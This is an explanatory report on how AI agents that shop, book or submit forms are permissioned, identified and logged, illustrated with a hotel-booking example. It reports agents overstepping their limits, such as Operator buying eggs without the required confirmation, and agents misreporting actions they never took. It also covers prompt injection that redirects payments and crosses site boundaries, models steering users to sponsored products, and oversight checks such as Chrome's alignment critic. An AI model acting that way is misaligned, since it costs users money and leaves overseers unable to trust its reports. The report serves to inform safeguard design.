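# Permission controls, identity verification and action logging for AI agents that purchase, book or submit data on a user's behalf

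## How an AI agent buys, books or submits for a user, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, filling in forms or paying. An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can act on pages, often in accounts the user has already logged into. Several large technology companies now offer consumers agents that shop, reserve hotel rooms and complete online forms. OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents called Dots and Muse in September 2026, and Anthropic released a preview of its own, Claude Duet, in October, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

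When such an agent makes a mistake, there is no settled rule for whether the user, the company behind the agent, the seller or a bank bears the cost. Courtney Robinson of the open finance platform Akoya told an industry panel in June 2026 that liability was "wide open" and that companies were negotiating it one by one, as Kahn reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026). Applying any rule will require establishing the facts of each case, mainly through permission controls, identity checks and action logs.

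### A hotel room in Lisbon

In an invented case, a user asks an agent for a refundable hotel room in Lisbon for 14 to 17 May at no more than $600. The agent books a non-refundable room for 21 to 24 May at $584.

The booking meets the instruction's conditions on city and price but not those on dates and refundability. Because the room is non-refundable, booking the wrong week may cost the user the full $584. The user could have cancelled a refundable room and lost only some time.

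A $600 spending limit would allow this booking because the price is $584. Lowering the limit to $580 would stop it, but would also stop a correct booking at $590. Restricting the agent to hotel sites would not stop it. To catch the error, a control has to compare the booking's dates and cancellation terms with what the user asked for.

### Two routes to a booking

In the first route, the agent uses web pages made for people. Google's Chrome browser offers this as "auto browse", which runs on the company's Gemini model. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives the steps. The user types a request, Gemini returns a plan, and the user checks it and clicks to start. The agent chooses which sites to visit and may share the user's personal information with them. It can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in. If the user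 allows it, Google's password manager will sign in to other sites without giving Gemini the password.

On the hotel site, the agent reads the page, picks an action such as opening the calendar, and repeats this until it reaches the payment step. Chrome may then hand the task back to the user to finish the payment. Google's *The new era of browsing*, which announced the feature, also describes a pause for the user before a purchase. Google warns that its safeguards do not guarantee protection and tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

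Google's personal agent, Gemini Spark, can work in the user's own browser, where it starts with whatever access the user already has, or in a remote one. If a site asks for a sign-in in the remote browser, the agent stops until the user signs in.

In the second route, the agent uses a checkout interface provided by the merchant instead of the page. This interface is a set of structured requests that outside software can send to the merchant's ordering system. For the Lisbon room, the agent would send the city, arrival and departure dates, and number of guests as separate fields. The merchant's system would return the available rooms with their prices and cancellation terms. The agent would then order one, attach a means of payment and receive a confirmation number.

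Merchants and agents need a common format for these messages. One candidate is the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* describes it as an interface for product search, purchases and customer service.

Google lets users book hotels in AI Mode, the chat interface of its search engine, but they still make the final choices by hand. The user chooses a hotel and room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay (Byers, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, 2026). The hotel or booking site remains the merchant of record, meaning the seller for the purposes of the card payment. This affects who handles a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it (Rijo, *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings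 with 10 partners in US rollout*, 2026).

Walmart, which is building its own interface for agents, the Agent Gateway, says that browsing agents can be slow and error-prone and sometimes get stuck (Rijo, 2026, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*). Walmart has an interest in moving agents to a channel it runs, but the complaint is plausible because page layouts can change and calendar widgets are easy to misread. Such an interface prevents only some kinds of mistake, since an agent that has the wrong week will still send the wrong date, such as 21 May, in a valid date field.

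### What each party can see and control

A card purchase involves at least five parties. Travel bookings often involve six, since the booking site and the hotel may be different companies.

| Party | What it can see of the Lisbon booking | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The original request, any approval prompt, the confirmation | The instruction, the permissions, the final approval if the agent asks for one |
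| Agent provider (the company that builds or runs the agent) | Usually the request, the pages or data that the agent read, and its actions | How the agent behaves, when it stops to ask, what it records |
| Website or merchant | The account, the room, the dates and the payment | Whether agents get in, what they can see, the cancellation terms |
| Card issuer (the bank or company that gave the user the card) | A hotel payment of $584 | Whether to approve the payment, and the first decision on a dispute |
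| Payment network (such as Visa or Mastercard) | The payment messages between the merchant's side and the issuer | The rules for payments and disputes on its cards |

The hotel does not see the user's request for 14 to 17 May unless someone sends it. As far as the hotel knows, it supplied what the customer ordered, a non-refundable room for 21 to 24 May. The card issuer knows even less, because an ordinary request to approve a card payment does not include the cancellation terms. The agent provider usually has the fullest record, but it is also one of the parties the user may want to blame.

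This split follows from how companies have divided the work. In June 2026 Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplies the technology that makes decisions and initiates purchases, while Visa supplies payment authorization and fraud monitoring. It also reports that banks worry about the fraud claims that could follow when an agent uses a customer's card.

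Submitting data involves fewer parties. If an agent submits an insurance application with the wrong date of birth, there may be no card issuer to complain to and no payment to reverse. Many restaurant reservations are similar. At the panel Kahn covered, Ben Leventhal, who runs a dining rewards company, said payment fraud worried him less with reservations because diners usually pay at the restaurant. But he said identifying the agent was still an unsolved problem.

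### Three questions

What did the user allow? Which agent acted, and for whom? What did the agent do?

If the only evidence is the hotel's record of the order, it can't show who was responsible for a wrong booking, because the order would look the same in each of several cases. The user may have typed the wrong week, or the agent may have misread the right one. The hotel's calendar may have jumped to the next available dates without the agent noticing. The user may have approved a summary saying "21 to 24 May, non-refundable" without reading it. A stranger may even have got into the account and sent their own agent.

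*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do, and auditability, which lets the parties check that claims and credentials remain unaltered. Auditability in this sense is narrower than a check of what the agent did. An intact credential can show that the agent had permission to book hotels, but not which dates it selected.

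Companies already use measures that partly answer these questions. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists confirmation prompts, limits on purchase size, protocols that signal an agent's authority to other parties, and action logs, which are time-ordered records of what an agent saw, did and had permission to do. A confirmation prompt mostly addresses the first question and a log mostly addresses the third, so a provider that has one still needs the other.

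### Delegation and impersonation

The second question is hard to answer today because of how most agents log in. According to Walmart, an agent that shops on its site signs in with the customer's own credentials, and the agent's purchases then appear with the customer's "without any differentiation". Acting through the user's own login is called impersonation, and it leaves the site unable to tell the user and the agent apart. The word does not imply fraud here, since the user has usually agreed to the arrangement and may have set it up.

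Delegation means giving an agent authority to act for the user while keeping agent and user distinguishable. South and colleagues set a stricter standard, authenticated delegation, under which third parties must be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions needed for specific actions. They compare this to letting an application read one's calendar. For booking a flight, they prefer authenticating the agent at a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces an explicit spending limit, rather than putting card details into the agent's prompt and hoping that it keeps to the budget.

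In *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, published on 21 October 2026, Walmart promised to launch Agent Profiles within a month. Each agent will get its own profile inside the customer's account, and its purchases will appear separately. The customer can approve every order or set a spending limit, with $50, $100 and $200 given as examples, and can switch the profile off. Rijo, reporting on the plan, noted that Walmart did not specify whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month.

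If the Lisbon hotel had such profiles, its records would show which agent made the booking, so no one would think the user had made it personally. But the booking would still go through with the wrong dates, because a profile with a $600 limit doesn't restrict dates.

Impersonation has the advantage of working on almost any site without the site's cooperation. Delegation requires the merchant to build support for it, and a merchant that can recognize agents can also turn them away, so users who want to choose their own agent have some reason to be wary of delegation. Impersonation worries merchants because they cannot set separate terms for an agent that looks like an ordinary customer.

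### Tokens, hashes and signatures

For delegation to work, the agent needs something to show, and the other side needs a way to check it.

An access token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The service issues it after the user agrees, and the agent presents it instead of a password. The actions a token permits are called its scope. A token can expire, and the service can cancel it without changing the user's password. An ordinary token works for anyone who steals it. A payment token similarly replaces a card number, and its issuer can restrict it to one agent, merchant or amount.

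A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Finding two texts with the same hash should be infeasible. If someone stored the hash of the Lisbon request in a safe place, a later edit from "14" to "21" would show up as a mismatch, though the hash would not reveal who made the edit.

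A digital signature adds the who. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In a typical scheme, to sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes the hash H(*m*) and uses the private key to produce a signature:

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*). The check succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed that exact message.

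A valid signature on "Lisbon, refundable, 14 to 17 May, at most $600" would be good evidence that someone with the user's key approved those words. It could not show whether the user or a thief signed, and the agent could still book the wrong week.

### What agents can buy in late 2026

Agents can order household goods from retailers that admit them. Dent (2026) reported in September, in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, that Booking.com has its own agent for trips, concert tickets and restaurants. Google began rolling out hotel checkout in AI Mode in August, in the United States and in English only, with ten partners. For flights, AI Mode still sends the traveler to the airline or a booking site to buy the ticket.

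Much depends on whether the seller allows the agent. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Stoltz (2026) reported in November, in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, that United Airlines has banned agents from booking flights for customers. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents while promoting its own, and has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over purchases made by Perplexity's Comet browser.

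Shoppers use AI far more readily for advice than for buying. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, according to LAist's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust generative AI to handle transactions for them. It also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

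Agents are still unreliable shoppers. Visa tested 22 of them on 15 shopping tasks each, for a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance, and according to Wahba, only 57% of the tasks ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Visa wants to sell payment services for agents, so it had little reason to understate their performance.

For now, many products keep a person involved at the last step. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature OpenAI released in November to US Pro subscribers, requires a security check for every purchase. Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, but its product chief, Jack Forestell, told Ortutay and Sweet he thinks that after a thousand such approvals, the agent will ask whether the user would like it to stop checking.

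## How agents make costly mistakes, and how often

The Lisbon booking could have gone wrong in several ways, which the table sorts by cause. Who should be held responsible depends on the cause.

| Cause | How it could produce a bad Lisbon booking | Whose conduct comes into question first |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The user asks for "a few nights in May" and gets a week that doesn't suit | The user, or the agent provider if the agent should have asked |
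| Misread instruction or page | The user asks for 14 to 17 May and the agent picks 21 to 24 May | The agent provider |
| Action beyond the request | The user asks for prices and the agent books a room | The agent provider |
| Manipulation by a page or seller | The site reveals a fee at the last step and the agent accepts it | The hotel or booking site, or an outsider who planted text there |
| Provider's conflict of interest | The agent favors a dearer hotel that pays its provider | The agent provider |

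A costly mistake can have more than one cause. An agent that accepts a hidden fee was misled by the page's design and also failed to check the total, so both the seller and the agent's provider owe an explanation.

Most of the evidence comes from mock shops, where researchers know the right purchase in advance and can change one thing at a time. Models improve quickly, so the 2025 results below are better evidence about past models than current ones.

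### Vague and misread instructions

Agents can make mistakes because users leave out relevant information. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company had its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, with real goods and a $100 budget each. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and nobody could intervene after that. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste well but had little information to go on. Anthropic chose the short interview and the absence of approvals, so it would be odd to blame the user for this mistake.

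Agents also guess when a request leaves something unstated. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol requests with two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop with a long battery life. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the first preference. When the researchers swapped the order, it followed the new first preference in 41 of 50 runs. Its explanations presented the first preference as the user's priority. A user who makes such a request probably doesn't know that the order affects what the agent buys.

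In other cases the instruction is clear but the agent misreads something. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, in February 2025, in an account reprinted by the NZ Herald. He asked it to find a cheaper internet plan than his, which cost $68 a month. Operator reported a plan at $13, but it had missed a minus sign. The page offered "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current bill. In another task, Operator got a date wrong on a calendar, the same error as in the Lisbon example.

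*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors with a mock shop called ACES, which shows the agent eight products in two rows of four and shuffles their positions between trials. The leading models of mid-2025 almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, color or brand. They were worse at noticing small advantages that nobody had pointed out. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper one in about 9% of trials. When the only difference was that one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 missed that product in about 15% of trials, and the older GPT-4o missed it in 71.7%. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

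Completing a whole shopping trip is harder for agents than making a single choice. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), agents built on models that anyone can download ended with exactly the right cart in 30% to 57% of runs. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, also tended to report actions it had never taken, so its account of a purchase would be poor evidence of what happened.

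*HarnessX* (2026) classified the failures of agents on WebShop, an older simulated store. Early on, many agents repeatedly reworded searches and paged through results without buying. After the researchers reduced this behaviour, 46% of the failures involved the wrong product, and 17% involved a nearly right product with a wrong detail, such as size or sleeve length. A spending limit would catch few of these errors.

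Agents complete far fewer tasks on live websites than earlier results suggested, according to the overview in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). But an agent may fail on a live site because the site blocked it or left out information it needed, so a low score there only partly measures the agent's mistakes.

### Purchases nobody asked for

In his best-known test, Fowler told Operator only to look for the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver to his address. He logged in to grocery services so that it could compare prices. The logins also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there.

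Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart. A few minutes after Fowler walked away from his computer, his card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip and a priority fee. With delivery and other charges, the total came to $31.43, the figure recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator itself reported $19.68.

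OpenAI's safeguards required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had failed to follow those safeguards, and said it was making the confirmation requirements stricter.

Responsibility is unusually easy to assign here because Fowler had asked for a search, and OpenAI had a rule against buying without confirmation and admitted that the rule had failed. If he had typed "get me the cheapest eggs", OpenAI could have argued that he had asked for a purchase, but it would still have been responsible for the missing confirmation. The case also shows how a login can give an agent more power than the user intended. A single incident with a preview product that cost $200 a month is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

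Adding extra items to the cart is a milder form of the same fault. In the test of downloadable models, Qwen3.5-35B found 85% of the wanted products, more than any other agent. But about 11% of the items it put in its carts did not belong there, a higher share than for five agents that achieved the user's goal less often. A simple success rate would hide this, because it counts a failure whether the agent spends money on something the user didn't want or just can't find the product.

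### Pressure from sellers and their pages

The way shops arrange their pages to influence people also influences agents. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a given product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that an agent would pick a product from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it slightly. Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce its effect much.

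Allouah and colleagues repeated the test with the web page replaced by a plain ranked list of product data, like one a merchant's checkout interface might supply, and rank and badges still had an effect. They also asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In a quarter of the experiments, the rewrite significantly raised that product's market share, once by 23.6 percentage points.

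How much money is a sales line worth? Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed agents two matched products and added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps. If *S*(*g*) is the share of trials in which the agent still picks it at a premium of *g* percent, the sentence's price-equivalent is:

PE = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

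At equal prices, six of the wordings each won at least 95% of trials, so they looked equally strong. But their effects were equivalent to price differences of 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. One of the wordings with a larger effect, "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", gave the same information as the competing product's "1 out of 10 buyers returns it".

Some caution is needed with these figures because the models were mostly older ones, with GPT-4o as the reference, and the agents had to choose between two products and could not look further. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product is also informative if true, and a sensible person might pay a little extra for that product. But the seller writes the claim, and the agent in the test could not check it.

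The *CAVEAT* study tested newer models on complete purchases. Li and colleagues built nine mock marketplaces, including ones for lodging, groceries and food delivery. Each of the 52 tasks had exactly one best product for the user. The agents did every task in a neutral marketplace and again in one that used eight common sales techniques at once, including sponsored placement, preselected extras and fees that appear late. The catalog and prices were the same in both.

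Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% of the time in the other marketplaces. For GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, the strongest model in that comparison, the rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Product prominence caused much of the decline. When researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results in one test, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 in 60 runs.

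Newer models resist sales techniques better. On the general retail tasks, with these techniques switched on and reasoning set low, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so 11.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7%. With reasoning set high, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.0%. But when the catalog grew from about 70 products to more than 2,000, the same model at the same setting fell from 90.0% in the neutral version to zero in 50 attempts with the sales techniques on. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product.

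Li and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the large catalog from zero to 80.0% without changing the model. They made the agent write down the user's objective before it browsed and check its decision before it paid. A provider that leaves out such a check would find it harder to blame the marketplace for the agent's mistakes.

The marketplaces in *CAVEAT* steered buyers with ordinary commercial methods. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested cruder tricks on five agents, with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One trick inflated the total shown at checkout by 20%, and another added an item to the cart that nobody had requested.

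When the agents had only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, they completed the purchase in every run that reached the manipulated cart or total. The researchers then gave them explicit rules to check that the cart held only what the user requested, check the total, and stop if something was wrong. Acceptance of unrequested items fell to between 11% and 27% of runs, but the agents still accepted the inflated total in 75% to 100%. GPT-5.1 accepted it every time, though it caught larger discrepancies more often.

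In the test with unrequested items, GPT-5.1 also completed fewer of its tasks with the explicit rules (9%) than with the general warning (53%). A user might well switch off a safeguard that stops so many purchases.

### Bargaining with other agents

Sellers will also have agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. A business gained far more from answering quickly than from offering a better deal.

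When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total value that customers got from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with more options, most of the agents contacted only a few businesses.

Some newer models bargain harder. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents ran simulated online stores and bought stock from suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 never accepted a supplier's opening quote. This doesn't prove that the first-offer problem has gone, because haggling is a different skill from comparing several offers.

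The same test shows how losses can build up unnoticed. Some suppliers were fraudulent and delivered less than the agent had paid for, but agents received no message identifying which supplier had sent a bad batch. Of the 1,141 agreements that agents made with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for a product that the agent had bought from that supplier at least twice.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. The injected text is meant to replace the user's request, whereas a sales line gives the agent a reason to prefer one product, and the agent can weigh that reason against price. Injected text may come from the seller or from anyone else who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a review.

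Bansal and colleagues tested two levels of prompt injection in their market, along with fake credentials, invented popularity claims and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, did badly, and injected text often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

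These were 2025 models facing a handful of fixed attacks. Real attackers can keep changing their text until an attack works, and even a low success rate can matter to someone who uses an agent every day. Suppose, for illustration, that each injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Assigning responsibility is hard because the attacker may be impossible to find. The remaining parties are a user who gave a proper instruction, a website that displayed someone else's text, and a provider whose agent obeyed that text.

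### When the provider earns from the sale

An agent can also fail its user because its provider has something to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by giving models instructions that favored a sponsor. In one task, the model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83% of the time. According to a summary of the study by the AI marketing site Goodie, the rates were about 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and 18 of the 23 models chose the more expensive flight more than half the time.

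GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored alternatives in 94% of cases where doing so would interrupt a purchase, and Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24% of unfavorable comparisons.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the study shows only that models follow instructions, not that real products steer their users, because the researchers had told the models about the sponsorship. It adds that the cheapest flight from New York to Mumbai isn't always the best one. Both points are fair, but in a real product the provider would write those instructions and the user would normally not see them. The study shows that a provider could get many current models to steer users in this way.

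There is some evidence that chatbots can steer people towards sponsored products. In two experiments with 2,012 participants, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared a chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books with ordinary search results. The chatbot got substantially more people to choose the sponsored books, according to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The researchers had picked those books at random. When they let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, they found no significant drop in how much the chatbot group valued its books. So the chatbot changed people's choices without measurably leaving them worse off, at least for cheap e-books.

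### From test scores to real losses

None of these percentages is the share of purchases on which users lose money. A rough formula shows what is missing:

expected loss per purchase = chance of a wrong purchase × chance that nobody catches it in time × money the user can't get back

Suppose, using invented rates, that an agent books the wrong room 5% of the time and the user catches half of those errors at the approval prompt. If the room costs $584 and is non-refundable, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $584, or $14.60 per booking. A refundable room would bring that loss close to zero. Laboratory tests mostly measure the agent's error rate, often in conditions designed to produce failures.

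They also count some harmless outcomes as failures. In the large *CAVEAT* catalog, all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed purchases met the user's stated requirements, but a better product existed in the other 87 pages. The user might have lost a few dollars, or nothing they would care about. The inflated totals in the study by Shi and colleagues are closer to a real loss, since the user pays 20% extra for nothing.

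Counting complaints would understate the losses, because people don't always notice them. In parallel runs of Anthropic's trading experiment, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 traded for some employees. Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

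Public figures on actual disputes are scarce. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October 2026 that several large banks had warned customers they might have to pay for an agent's misunderstandings. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gave similar advice in November. Neither article gives the number of such disputes or the amount people have lost. The AI Incident Database entry on the eggs is based on a single newspaper report.

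Banks would have trouble counting these disputes even if they wanted to, because when an agent impersonates a customer, the bank learns that an agent was involved only if the customer mentions it. Walmart plans to list each agent's orders separately, which would at least let it compare how often customers return items their agents bought with how often they return items they chose themselves.

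## Permission settings and approval prompts in AI browsers

An approval prompt is a request for the user to confirm an action before the agent takes it. If one had appeared before Operator bought the eggs, Fowler could have refused. Prompts are one of several controls in an AI browser. By the time an agent reaches the hotel's "Book" button, the browser may already have limited which sites the agent can open, which accounts it can use and which kinds of action it can take.

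### Which sites the agent can open

Some products mostly let the user decide when the browser must ask for approval. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, asks before it opens a new website unless the user changes the setting. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists two looser settings. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT checks the address and asks only if it seems unsafe. OpenAI advises against "Always allow", which lets ChatGPT open every site. The user can also allow or block individual sites.

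Chrome makes more of the decision itself. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that sorts sites into two groups for each task. The agent can read pages in both groups but can click and type only on those in the second. For the Lisbon task, a review site might belong in the first group and the hotel's own site in the second. The agent's main model proposes sites, and a separate gate decides whether each one is relevant. The gate receives no web content, so text planted on a page can't influence it directly. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, said that Google had first built a simpler version that tracked only the second group.

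Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has two versions of its side panel. In the older one, Claude can propose a plan listing the sites it would use, and the user approves both together, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In the newer one, a user who chooses manual approval can allow all actions on a site, allow a single action or refuse. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says Claude cannot open some kinds of site, such as those known for pirated content, and asks before opening financial sites.

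These limits matter most when someone manipulates the agent. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one site from reading content on another, so a hotel's page can't read the user's email in the next tab. An agent that can read both tabs can carry information between them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study from April 2026, found that seven AI browsers differed widely in how they handled this. In the least restrictive cases, a malicious site could use a successful prompt injection to make the agent bypass the policy and steal content from other sites.

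### Which accounts the agent can use

Fowler's grocery logins gave Operator access to his saved cards, so it matters whether an agent starts out logged in. Gemini in Chrome starts out logged in to any site where the user is signed in. ChatGPT's cloud browser starts with no logins and keeps its own cookies. When a site requires a login, the user types the password into a secure form hidden from the model.

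After a user signs in to a site, the cloud browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Someone who signed in to a booking site in March to compare prices might not expect the agent to be able to book there in May.

ChatGPT can also work in accounts the user already has open in Chrome. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's Chrome extension in October 2026. In Chat mode it can read the user's open tabs, and in Work mode it can also fill in forms and send messages. Choosing a mode is therefore a permission decision, though users may not recognize it as one. A more cautious user could choose the browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app, which does not share Chrome's logins and asks before using a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT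 desktop app*.

Anthropic recommends running Claude in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This protects those accounts even if the agent behaves badly, but the user has to set up the profile and remember to use it.

### Barred actions, approvals and takeovers

Some actions are off limits whatever the user permits. Anthropic's permissions guide bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. But the company's safety page omits purchases from its shorter list of barred actions and says users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes for them. In a dispute over a mistaken booking, the user could cite the permissions guide and Anthropic could cite the safety page.

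Other actions need the user's approval. Google says Gemini in Chrome is meant to ask before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. It may also ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. ChatGPT's cloud browser should ask before any action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user financially or legally. For example, it should ask before booking on a hotel's site even if the user has already allowed it to use that site.

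Perplexity's Comet may ask whether users want to do a task themselves, let the agent do it once, or give the agent lasting permission. Comet still pauses before logins and purchases, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*.

| Product | Small steps, such as opening the calendar | The final booking or payment |
|---|---|---|
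| Gemini in Chrome | Goes ahead once the user has approved the plan | Aims to ask, or has the user finish the step |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Goes ahead on sites it has permission to use | Asks in the chat; the user may have to finish some transactions |
| Claude in Chrome (newer side panel) | By default, an automated check reviews each step | The permissions guide bars purchases |
| Comet | Goes ahead if the user has allowed it, once or always | Asks first |

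In OpenAI's earlier browser, Atlas, the agent paused on sensitive sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT.

Other prompts matter when an agent submits data without paying for anything. For the insurance application with the wrong date of birth, Chrome aims to ask the user before it submits the form. Claude needs explicit permission to enter "potentially sensitive information", so the product has to determine whether a date of birth qualifies. In either case, the prompt does little to help the user catch the error unless it shows the date.

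The makers hedge these promises, so a purchase doesn't prove that the user saw a prompt. Parker wrote that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, and Google lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini can make.

### Rules inside and outside the model

The reliability of a rule depends on what enforces it. One of OpenAI's sample requests for its Chrome extension asks ChatGPT to fill out a registration form "and stop before submitting". The model will normally comply, but the instruction doesn't disable the submit button, so a successful prompt injection could still make the model submit the form.

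Software outside the model can enforce the rule instead, by holding a click the model proposes until the user confirms it. A manipulated model can still propose the click but cannot carry it out without that confirmation.

Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses. Without that check, a malicious page could tell the agent to open an address on the attacker's server with the user's passport number at the end, and the server would record the number.

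Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal, which a fixed list can't do. The critic can veto an action. It receives a description of the action but not the content of the page, whereas Anthropic's automated check for Claude in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot.

Text on the page might mislead a check that reads it, but a check without access to the page has less information and might miss that the hotel's calendar shows the wrong week. Google says its critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but the critic is itself a model and can make mistakes.

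*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a research survey, separates information that may influence an agent's decision from authority to approve an action. For example, an agent can use the price on a hotel's page, but the page can't approve the purchase on the user's behalf. OpenAI applies the same principle to site tools, which are functions that a website makes available directly to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. The page also describes an extra review before each use of a tool, but it does not specify how much of this protection works independently of the model.

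Zhou and Zhang describe systems that inspect an agent's requests before they reach a website, and note that the precision of these systems depends on how well their rules match the requests. For example, to block a booking for the wrong week, the software has to identify which part of the request holds the arrival date. Finding the date is easier with a merchant's checkout interface than on an ordinary web page.

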